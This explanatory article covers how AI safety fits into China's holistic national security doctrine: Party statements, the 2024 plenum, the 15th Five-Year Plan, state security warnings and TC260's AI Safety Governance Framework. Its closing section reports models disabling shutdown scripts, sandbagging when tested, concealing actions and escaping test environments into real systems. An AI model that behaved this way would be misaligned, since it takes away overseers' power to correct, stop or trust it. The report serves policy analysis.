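# AI safety within China's holistic national security concept

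## What the holistic national security concept is

The holistic national security concept (*zongti guojia anquan guan*) is the doctrine that guides the Chinese Communist Party's security policy. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set it out in April 2014. It treats many fields of security, from the military and the economy to food, data and outer space, as parts of one system under the Party's leadership. It makes the survival of Party rule the foundation for the rest. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the twenty fields now on the official list.

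The doctrine has no settled English name. The Chinese government's translators write "a holistic approach to national security", while other translators prefer "overall", "comprehensive" or "total". The fullest official account for foreign readers is China's first white paper on national security, *China's National Security in the New Era*, which the government published in May 2025.

### Origins and the 2015 law

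The Party's Central Committee decided to set up a Central National Security Commission in November 2013, before the doctrine appeared. Xi explained why in a text reprinted in Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a reader for the university's Party study groups. He argued that China was under pressure to defend its sovereignty, security and development interests abroad, and its political security and social stability at home. He added that risks were multiplying and that no strong central body coordinated the existing security agencies.

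Xi chairs the commission and presented the concept at its first full meeting, on 15 April 2014. In the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), an annotated translation from a Party handbook, the editors explain the concept's central distinction. "Traditional" security concerns territory and foreign armies, while "non-traditional" security concerns dangers that soldiers cannot remove but that could do as much damage as a military defeat. Xi told officials to give both equal weight.

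The editors see little new in the concept's substance. Mao Zedong warned that Western powers would try to overthrow communist states from within, and the Soviet collapse convinced later leaders that he was right. Xi's predecessors regularly cautioned officials about dissent, protest and online media. The editors argue that Xi turned these scattered warnings into a system, which a Leninist party needs before it can reorganise the bureaucracy. The reorganisation followed. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the 2020 security law for Hong Kong, more formal security education and a large body of new security legislation among the achievements of the first ten years.

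Article 2 of the National Security Law of 2015 gives the legal definition of security. Hellström translates it in Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms. It defines security as the "relative absence" of international or domestic threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable development and other major interests, together with the ability to maintain that condition.

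Both halves of the definition give the state broad discretion. If the absence of threats is only relative, no official can declare the work finished. If ability is part of the definition, building up laws, agencies and technology counts as security work even when there is no particular threat. The list also puts the power to govern first, and because the same law commits the state to Party leadership, Hellström concludes that state security "should ultimately be understood as security for the Party".

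### People's security, political security and the national interest

A three-part formula organizes the doctrine, with people's security as the purpose, political security as the foundation, and the national interest as the standard.

People's security has its ordinary meaning of protecting lives, health and property. Political security is narrower than the English phrase suggests. The white paper defines its core as the security of state power and the political system, meaning the Communist Party's governing position and the socialist system. The national interest determines what officials should defend, and the government's list of core interests follows almost the same order as the 2015 law, from state power through sovereignty, unity and territory to the people's wellbeing and sustainable development. Other kinds of security have supporting roles. Economic security is the base; military,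 technological, cultural and social security are safeguards; and international security is a support.

The purpose and the foundation can conflict. For example, news of a dangerous product or an epidemic might protect the public but embarrass the Party. Officially, no such conflict can exist, because the Party, the people and the country are "an inseparable whole". Xi has described the three parts as an organic unity in which political security guarantees the other two.

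Yet the doctrine still ranks the different kinds of security. The Chinese text of the white paper puts political security "in first place" and calls it the lifeline of national security. The government argues that without it, China would fragment and the people's long-term interests would go unprotected. It does not also argue that Party rule should give way where it endangers the people. When the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen members, discussed security strategy in 2021, it insisted on "the primacy of political security", in the translation by Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021). *China Security and Risk Tracker* (Legarda and Drinhausen, 2025), published by the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes political security as non-negotiable at the top of the hierarchy. The doctrine contains no public procedure for weighing one kind of security against another. It reserves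 "absolute leadership" over security work to the Party, so the Party decides, and the texts give it strong reason to favor political security.

This ranking also affects fields that are not obviously political. The white paper directs officials to plan security in every other domain from the standpoint of political security, to keep risks from spreading between domains, and to stop nonpolitical risks from becoming political ones. By that logic, a bank failure or a faulty AI system matters both for the harm it does and for the unrest it might cause.

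### The list of domains and the entry of AI

Xi named eleven kinds of security in a 2014 speech. The white paper lists twenty, and the government says the scope "adjusts dynamically as the country develops".

| When the domain joined the list | Domains |
|---|---|
| Xi's speech, April 2014 | politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information (now "cyberspace"), ecosystems, resources, nuclear |
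| Between the speech and 2022 | overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology |
| Since 2022 | finance, food, artificial intelligence, data |

AI was added to the list in stages. On 18 November 2021, the Politburo met to consider the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025, which China has never published. The state news agency Xinhua, as translated by Neican, reported that the leaders called for faster improvement in governing "biosecurity, cyber security, data security and artificial intelligence security". The state newspaper China Daily reported the same. Shen, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, described the meeting as a decision to increase the focus on technology security while tensions with Washington showed no sign of easing.

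That is an early and authoritative use of the phrase "artificial intelligence security", but it appears in a list of tasks. AI is not on the report's separate list of priority domains (political, economic, social, technological and non-traditional security). Five months later, in April 2022, the commission's office issued the handbook that the Center for Strategic Translation has translated into English. Under technological security, the handbook lists AI first among the scientific frontiers that China should race to occupy. It also lists AI first, ahead of gene editing and self-driving cars, among the fields for which the state needs early warning of risks and faster legislation.

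Legarda and Drinhausen write that AI has become a separate type of security since 2022, along with data, food and finance. The white paper of May 2025 lists it nineteenth, between biology and data. The official record shows that the Politburo named AI security as a task in November 2021 and that AI was a separate domain by May 2025.

AI's place on the list shows that it falls within the security system's duties and that officials may treat problems with AI as national security problems. It is weak evidence of how much Chinese leaders worry about AI, since the list also includes the polar regions.

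### How the doctrine differs from narrower ideas of national security

In conventional international relations theory, national security means protecting the state from external and usually military threats. No authority stands above states, so each must guard itself against the others. In *Towards a global security studies*, Nyman (2023) compared this idea with a close reading of 140 Chinese speeches, laws and policy documents from 1926 to 2022, and found two lasting differences. Chinese leaders seek to protect the party-state, not just the state, and they do not look mainly abroad for threats.

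Nyman treats the Chinese and Western ideas of national security as partly related. Chinese leaders borrowed institutions from the Soviet Union and vocabulary from Europe and the United States, and reworked both to suit the Party. The Western idea also changed, expanding to include non-military dangers after the Cold War and more internal ones after the attacks of September 2001.

Blanchette draws a sharper contrast in *Ideological Security as National Security*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Blanchette observes that democratic governments are still debating whether new technologies and global supply chains belong under national security, while Xi's government has already fused economics, culture, technology and governance with security. Blanchette calls the result "a highly expansionist political-ideological construct" that has absorbed nearly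 all policymaking.

Legarda and Drinhausen also find that the expansion is deliberate. The doctrine requires officials to use every tool they have to respond to known threats and look for new ones. Officials at all levels of Party and state must study it, which gives them more reason to report a new danger than to argue that something is not a security matter. The two analysts read the white paper as the latest step in a long process of turning policy questions into security questions, and they expect more laws, more coordinating bodies and more measures that reach beyond China's borders. The government's own statement that the list adjusts dynamically supports their main point. The government denies that it stretches the idea of national security too far, and makes that complaint only about other countries' trade and technology controls.

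Legarda and Drinhausen infer from the four newest domains that the leadership currently worries about financial stability, meeting the population's basic needs and depending on foreign technology. On this reading, the leadership added AI to the list at least partly because of the technology conflict with the United States, which is a different concern from the fear that AI systems themselves might be dangerous.

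### AI in the 2025 white paper

The white paper covers both concerns, but only briefly. According to its survey of the world situation, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology give people unprecedented abilities but also bring "unpredictable risks and challenges", which could reshape the international security landscape. In a later section on emerging fields, within the chapter on Chinese modernization, the government admits that technology has advanced faster than the means of governing it and calls this a major long-term problem for all countries.

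The government describes what it has done about AI safety in a single sentence, which reports that it has established a system for regulating and assessing AI safety and has improved protective measures covering personnel, technology, infrastructure and management. Elsewhere it promises faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving. In a passage on scientific self-reliance that also mentions high-end chips and industrial software, it names AI as a field in which China must invest early. On the international side, it cites its Global AI Governance Initiative and a United Nations resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. None of these passages describes a specific way an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

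The chapter on development and security is more revealing for AI. In it, the government calls development its "primary task" and security its "top priority", and compares the two to the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart. One sentence goes beyond balancing the two. The Chinese literally means that not developing is the greatest insecurity, though the official English version is the milder "stagnation leads to insecurity". An official who wanted to slow down AI for the sake of safety would have to reckon with that sentence, since under the doctrine falling behind is also a security failure. In the same chapter, the government also writes that development is impossible without security, and that the state must draw clear lines and guard them.

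The white paper pairs China's own security with "common security." The government argues that no country should place its security above that of others or pursue it at their expense. The paper describes the Global Security Initiative, Xi's set of proposals for international order, as the "global element" of the holistic concept. This commitment has firm limits, since the government also names four red lines for its dealings with the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. Two of the four restate political security and development as conditions that other countries must accept. Legarda and Drinhausen expect the language of common security to also help Beijing compete, by winning partners in the developing world and loosening American alliances.

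### The word *anquan* and the terms for AI risk

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety", which usually means freedom from accidents, and "security", which means protection from adversaries. Context normally shows which one a Chinese writer intends. The English version of the white paper uses "workplace safety" when it gives figures for *anquan* accidents in factories and mines, and "political security" for *zhengzhi anquan*, the protection of Party rule from its enemies.

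With AI, the context often doesn't show whether *anquan* means safety or security. The government's translators used both words, rendering *rengong zhineng anquan* as "AI safety and security", and they did the same for nuclear power and biology. Neican and China Daily both chose "security" for the Politburo's phrase of 2021. Someone reading only the English might think the Politburo meant hackers and foreign rivals, but the Chinese covers a malfunctioning system equally well. Translations of institutions' names also vary. *Guojia anquan* is "national security" in the name of Xi's commission and "state security" in the name of the intelligence ministry.

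Three more terms come from the international discussion of AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models, mainly through loss of control or through help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese word *anquan* covers all these risks, along with leaked data, forbidden political content and dependence on foreign chips.

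### Who handles AI

The Data Security Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), gives an idea of how the doctrine turns into a division of labour. Article 4 requires work on data security to follow the holistic concept. Article 5 gives strategy and coordination to the central leadership body for national security. Under Article 6, ministries supervise data in their own industries, while the police and the state security organs act within their own remits. The law governs data and not AI as such, but responsibility for AI is spread across several bodies in a similar way. Four of them matter most here:

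- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes binding rules for algorithms and generative AI, and requires companies to register many public-facing models.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts technical standards for AI and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and countermeasures.
- The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, handles AI as a matter of espionage, leaked secrets and subversion, and issues public warnings about it.
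- The Foreign Ministry represents China in AI diplomacy, at the United Nations and with other governments, and promotes the Global AI Governance Initiative.

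## What Party leaders and the security ministry say about AI risk

Since the Politburo named AI security as a task in 2021, the Communist Party's top bodies have spoken publicly about AI risks only a handful of times, usually in a sentence or two. Analysts read those sentences closely because lower-level officials have to act on them. The leaders seldom name a particular danger, so most of the evidence about what they mean comes from where a sentence appears in a document and from what ministries and local governments did afterwards.

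### Two meetings in spring 2023

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023 to discuss the economy. The official summary, in CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), has one sentence on AI, which follows a passage on electric cars, charging points and energy storage. The leaders told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create good conditions for innovation and "pay attention to risk prevention". They did not specify which risks they meant.

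No Politburo summary had promoted general AI before, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most tasks) or simply AI with many uses. The state-run *Economic Daily* explained the Politburo's phrase as meaning a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

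Beijing's city government followed up within weeks with two documents, mostly about shortages of computing power and training data. In the parts on safety, the city asked non-profit third parties to develop ways of evaluating models. It required regulators to assess any model with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning one that could sway public opinion on a large scale. It also encouraged research on "intent alignment", the technical problem of getting a model to do what people intend.

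A month later, on 30 May 2023, Xi chaired the first meeting of the National Security Commission under the new Central Committee, which Newsgd's *Xi highlights key national security tasks* describes. According to RNA News' *China's Xi Jinping calls for greater state control of AI*, the officials agreed to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence" as part of preparing for "dangerous storms". Heide quotes what appears to be the same line as a call for "a raised level of AI safety governance". The translations differ because *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", and the rest of the line does not show which sense Xi meant.

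### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

About once every five years, the Central Committee holds a plenum, or full meeting, that sets the direction of economic and social policy. At the July 2024 plenum, it promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the decision's official English text. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

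The promise does stand in the national security chapter. Chapter XIII begins by telling officials to apply the holistic approach fully, and then divides into four items:

- Item 50 deals with the coordination of national security work.
- Item 51 deals with "public security", in the sense of keeping the public safe from accidents and disasters.
- Item 52 deals with local order, policing and public complaints.
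- Item 53 deals with foreign sanctions, interference and China's interests abroad.

The AI clause comes at the end of item 51, after disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety. The same sentence promises to strengthen cybersecurity. So the Central Committee placed AI within the security system but grouped it with physical dangers to the public, separate from the passages on social control and hostile foreign powers.

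Official commentary in the following weeks did little to narrow the meaning. Sheehan found that the Party's own explainer mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not catastrophic risks. An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the international debate. Its author wanted research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Such commentary shows which ideas the Party will print, but doesn't commit the leadership to them.

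### Xi's study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. The Politburo holds study sessions roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures the leaders, and then Xi gives a speech. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at this one. It was the second session on AI, after one in October 2018, according to the translators' notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

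Most of Xi's speech was about catching up. In the translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi admitted "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He then discussed data, industrial uses, taxes, government procurement and education. He devoted two sentences to risk near the end, before a closing passage on international cooperation. He warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. To keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, he said, officials should quickly write laws, policies and ethical standards, and build a system for monitoring the technology, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies.

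The emergency response was new. In 2023 the Politburo had asked only for prevention, and a government that plans an emergency response is allowing for the possibility that prevention fails. Xi did not describe the emergency, but it could be an AI system that its operators can't shut down, an automated attack on a power grid, or a fake video that starts a run on a bank.

The word "controllable" (*kekong*), which Xi used twice in the speech, does not necessarily express a worry about losing control of AI. The first time, it described AI chips and software that China can develop without depending on foreigners. Sheehan points out that Party leaders had for years used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in contexts that suggested sovereignty and national security, not the behavior of AI systems. In 2025 the phrase came directly after a mention of monitoring and emergency response, which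 makes a technical meaning more plausible than before, but it is still not an explicit statement that people might lose control of AI.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The March 2026 annual session of China's legislature produced the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Five-year plans shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' careers. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the specialist newsletter AI Safety in China, counted thirty mentions of AI in the plan. The previous plan contained only a brief reference to AI safety technology.

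The main passage on risk in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, is in chapter 14. The government promises to strengthen its existing tools of algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessments. It also promises a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system", which would follow a product from development through use, with security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Those last three measures come almost word for word from Xi's speech eleven months earlier. The only harms the government names in the passage are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

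Chapter 14 belongs to the part of the plan on the digital economy. A separate part covers national security, and its chapters on the security system, economic security and public safety do not mention AI. The public safety chapter covers mostly the same topics as item 51 of the plenum decision, including food, drugs, biotechnology, workplace accidents and disaster relief, but omits AI, which item 51 included. Where the planners connect AI with security elsewhere, they mostly treat it as a tool, for example to improve early warning, command and policing.

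It seems more likely that the drafters put AI rules next to the rest of AI policy for convenience than that the leadership has come to see AI risk as a matter for ordinary technology regulators. The government's security white paper had listed AI as a security domain only ten months before. Either way, the position of a single clause is weak evidence of the leadership's views.

The planners also want China to explore "pathways towards general AI", a goal they put in a different chapter from the risk rules. Other officials at the session said a little more about safety. Premier Li Qiang called for better AI governance in his annual report on the government's work, the first such report to include that call. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, wanted faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The industry minister especially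 emphasized safety and insisted that AI must "remain under the control of people". The minister was speaking at a press conference, but the remark comes closer to loss of control than anything in the plan's passage on risk.

### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security mostly worries about people misusing AI or tampering with it. It published an article on AI in November 2023. In 2025 it warned about misuse of AI and about polluted training data, which is false or planted material that can cause a model to give wrong or harmful answers. Both warnings present vigilance by users and companies as the remedy.

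In April 2026, the minister gave a fuller account in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), an article for *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal. In *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China sorts the article's threats into six groups: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers.

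AI comes up in three places in the Chinese text of Chen's article. The first is a survey of world affairs, where Chen says the contest over technology has reached the stage of hand-to-hand fighting and cites the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence. Chen lists uses of AI in that war, from merging intelligence and identifying targets to supporting combat and shaping what people believe, and concludes that AI could change the form of war and even of human civilization. *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, led with this passage.

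Chen mentions AI a second time under the heading of resisting foreign blockades, where his concern is that China has too little of it. He wants the country to push ahead with AI research, industry and applications so that it can make the key technologies other countries refuse to sell. The third mention is of the ministry's plan to use AI to modernize its own networks and data systems.

Chen does not name loss of control as a threat. The closest reference is a short clause about studying and guarding against the "potential risks" of frontier technology. The clause comes between a call to break foreign chokeholds and a call to protect China's most important projects from foreign theft, which suggests Chen was thinking about rivals at least as much as about accidents. Chen does repeat the doctrine's instruction to keep other risks from becoming political ones, which would cover an AI accident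 that caused public anger.

The ministry's next notable warning was a narrower one about "AI relay stations", services that give a customer access to many companies' language models through a single connection. According to MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026), the ministry published a WeChat article in June 2026 that described cybersecurity, data-handling and national security risks from these services. A company that sends its documents through one has to trust an intermediary as well as the model's developer. MLex took the article as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from developers to the infrastructure around them.

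A counter-espionage agency can be expected to focus on spies, so the ministry's silence on loss of control is weak evidence about what the Politburo thinks. But the ministry's outlook does matter for policy, because if the security services have a strong voice in decisions about AI, they will bring to them the view that the worst outcomes come from foreign governments and from falling behind.

### How statements become rules

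A Politburo statement sets work for officials, but companies have nothing specific to comply with until a body with legal authority writes a rule. The plenum's promise of "oversight systems" has partly been turned into such rules.

The clearest legal result is the amended Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. The article covers both development and safety, as Xi's speeches do, and lists development first. It puts duties on the state and leaves developers' obligations to other rules. It does not list dangerous capabilities, require any tests or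 set a point at which a company must stop.

The Standing Committee's work report for 2026 promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent, and it expects legislators to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws one at a time.

The other channel is the national emergency plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, revised in February 2025 to include AI safety. The revision came seven months after the plenum and two months before Xi asked for an emergency response system. Ministries are supposed to write their own detailed plans based on the general one, but these seem to have been slow to arrive. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wrote an article in the *People's Daily* proposing an emergency mechanism for AI that would join several departments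 and hold regular drills, which suggests that no such mechanism was working yet.

Companies answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before the plenum met. Its requirements for chatbots are far more specific than anything in the law or the emergency plan. Much of the disagreement about what China means by AI safety is about how much weight to give those requirements.

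### The dispute over what "AI safety" means

Sheehan argues that official talk of AI safety has begun to include the extreme risks that worry scientists abroad. Wen Gao, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI by 2024, co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities, concluding that without countermeasures the result "will inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed a series of international warnings from 2023 on. Chinese academics have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, who compete with company executives for policymakers' attention, and Sheehan thinks their concerns are reaching senior officials. A committee advising the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control. Xi adopted the idea in the Global AI Governance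 Initiative in October 2023, nine months before the plenum clause.

Sheehan infers that the clause is probably about large-scale threats to the public, because it appears beside biosafety and disaster relief. Sheehan is confident that it isn't about what chatbots say, because the Central Committee dealt with generated content in another section. Sheehan is more cautious about the rest and calls the overall picture mixed.

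The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's language and its control of the media, published a reply by Alex Colville in July 2025. Colville writes that Chinese companies must register a model with the internet regulator and meet its standards before launching it, but does not discuss the plenum clause. One set of standards, published in March 2025 to take effect that November, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. It lists 31 main safety and security risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. One of the bodies that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

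Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's model suggested some programs, along with official ones. The test covered only three models and a few questions, but nobody seriously doubts the result, since the regulator requires this behavior. The test can't show whether the same companies also check their models for dangerous abilities. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that talks about catastrophic risk are worth having, but argues that Western researchers have mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared priorities. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to the standards, so Colville thinks they probably understood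 "safety" in the pledge the way the regulator does.

The two readings are therefore based on documents from different bodies. Applying both to the same passages helps show where each one holds.

Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause is the more convincing one, but by a smaller margin than the article suggests. Censorship would be an odd thing to list next to food poisoning and epidemics. Yet the item closest to the clause, in the same sentence, is cybersecurity, which for Chinese officials includes online content. The cybersecurity section of the 2026 plan covers rules on internet content and campaigns against online rumors as well as the defense of critical infrastructure. And the argument based on nearby items no longer works for the most recent text, because the planners moved AI away from public safety.

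Xi's speech of April 2025 also fits Sheehan's reading somewhat better. It speaks of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are terms used for floods and epidemics. The Politburo talks about online opinion openly when it wants to, and in November 2025 it devoted a whole session to the subject under the slogan of a clean and upright cyberspace (*At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies). But Xi has told the Politburo that a party that cannot master the internet cannot stay in power for long, and it would be strange if he had exempted AI from that rule.

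The five-year plan's provisions on lifecycle risk management and emergency response fit Sheehan's reading. Its provisions on algorithm registration and security assessments fit Colville's, because those are the internet regulator's tools and, by Sheehan's own account, the assessments in the early algorithm rules were aimed largely at politically sensitive content. The three harms named in the plan do not support the idea that extreme risks are a priority.

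Colville is right about the regulator's standards. Taken together, the passages suggest that the leaders use "AI safety" as a broad term that can include catastrophic risk, while the most detailed tests that companies face put political content first. TC260, the standards committee, discusses loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, but that document is guidance. Officials who put political security first and list other dangers below it are following the holistic doctrine, so censorship's place at the top of a list is weak evidence of how seriously they take the items further down.

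More speeches won't settle the matter, since almost any general phrase fits both readings. Sheehan proposed watching for a body like the British and American AI safety institutes, or a regulation that makes developers test for particular frontier risks. The details of such a regulation would matter more than its existence. If the state required tests for help with biological weapons, autonomous hacking or resistance to shutdown, and let the testers block a release, political control would not explain the requirement. Nor would it explain an emergency drill for a system that its operators could not stop. But if the "oversight systems" of 2024 turned out in practice to be the old registration process with a longer list of forbidden topics, Colville's reading would be the better one.

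The most telling test of a regulator would be a model that answers every political question correctly but gives real help to someone building a weapon. A regulator that cares about safety in Sheehan's sense would block its release, even though this would put a Chinese company at some disadvantage in a race the leadership badly wants to win.

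## How the AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risk

The standards committee TC260 names dozens of specific dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, whereas Party leaders name few when they speak about AI. TC260 has revised the framework every September since 2024, and the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, came out on 14 September 2026. The document contains a 48-page Chinese text followed by an English edition.

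### Who writes it and whether it binds anyone

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has guided all three versions of the framework. The official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Research, the regulator's data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies among TC260's partners for version 3.0. TC260 worked with the national computer emergency response centre on version 2.0. Contributors to that version included Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment article, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

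In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains that version 3.0 of the Framework is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use when they supervise AI products. Wen also expects companies to win users' trust by following it. The Framework probably carries more weight than ordinary advice because the regulator behind it also handles chatbot registration, which gives developers who want a smooth registration a reason to read it closely.

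### From classes of risk to countermeasures

TC260 works in three steps. It classifies the risks, proposes technical countermeasures, and then adds governance measures for the work that engineers can't do alone. The classes come from three ways of looking at AI:

- Inherent risks come from AI as an information technology, whose models, data and equipment always have some defects.
- Application risks come from AI as a tool, which people can use carelessly or maliciously.
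- Derivative risks come from AI as a science of imitating human intelligence, which can disturb society, culture and the environment, and could even lead to systems that escape human control.

The framework lists seventeen inherent risks. Model risks include hallucination, where a model states things that have no basis in fact, and attacks that use hidden instructions to bypass a model's safeguards. Algorithm risks include bias, fragility and the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions. Data risks include poisoned training data and the gradual decline of models trained on machine-generated text. The rest concern chips, software components and supply chains.

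One entry criticizes the safeguards of both closed and open models. Outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safety rules because the developer designs them alone, a criticism that applies mainly to the leading American companies. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. This second criticism applies to much of China's own industry.

The application class includes AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It also includes embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, where a misread sensor can injure someone and one faulty machine can disrupt a whole fleet, and the effects of AI on cybersecurity. Wen gives employment and ethics as examples of the derivative class. Version 2.0 already warned of a steep fall in demand for traditional labour and of people becoming emotionally dependent on AI.

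The chapter on countermeasures has one part for each class of risk, so an engineer who finds a risk in the catalogue can look up the corresponding response. These responses have varied in quality. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and told developers to keep sensitive material from those fields out of their training data. That instruction is specific enough to check whether a company has followed it. For defects that spread from open models into products built on them, TC260 recommended only stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

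According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring under the framework's governance measures. Companies carry the main responsibility and must build safety into every stage from design to retirement. TC260 also wants regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision and make some mistakes without punishment. A separate chapter has advice for developers, organizations that deploy and run AI, and users.

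At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked the authorities to watch both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Those terms match two of TC260's three classes, which suggests that the committee's classification has some standing with the leadership.

### Grading an invented case

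TC260 wants officials to grade each risk so that they know which to deal with first, and to choose countermeasures that fit the grade. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. TC260 introduced grading in version 2.0 of the framework and asked each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and a little bureaucratic.

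Suppose a provincial power company installs an AI agent that reads sensor data, schedules repairs and sends switching commands to substations serving four million homes. The setting raises the agent's risk grade because a mistake could cut off hospitals and water pumps. Its level of intelligence also raises the grade because it plans several steps ahead and acts without waiting for an engineer. So does its scale, since the whole province depends on it. An energy regulator would presumably give this agent the highest grade or one close to it.

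If the company confines the agent to one substation, the scale falls but the setting remains sensitive. If it instead uses the same model to answer customers' questions about their bills, the model still serves four million homes, but it can't affect the grid and would get a much lower risk grade. The scheme is useful because it makes officials consider what a system can affect as well as how capable it is.

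The strictest measures would apply to the agent with access to the whole grid. Version 2.0 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, along with human authority over final decisions. In a control room, that could mean a switch that cuts the agent's access to every substation and gives engineers back control of the grid. The switch would have to work even if the agent tried to keep its access.

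The scheme suits frontier risk less well. A developer's most capable model may spend months in a laboratory before a customer uses it, when the scale of use is tiny and the setting looks harmless. Yet Thorbecke (2026) recounts in the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of the company's test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. An official who averaged the three dimensions could have given that evaluation a modest grade. The scheme would grade such cases as high risk only if a very high level of intelligence were enough by itself.

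### Shutdown, deception and autonomous attacks

In the first two versions of the Framework, loss of control was a scenario about the future. Version 3.0 describes behavior that developers and testers have already reported. Under inherent risks, TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around its safeguards. It adds that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note gives examples from industry reports:

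- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favorable result.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of isolation and entered real systems outside.

TC260 names no companies, but the last example closely fits the OpenAI incident. Chinese models can have the same problem. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British AI Security Institute test environment in August.

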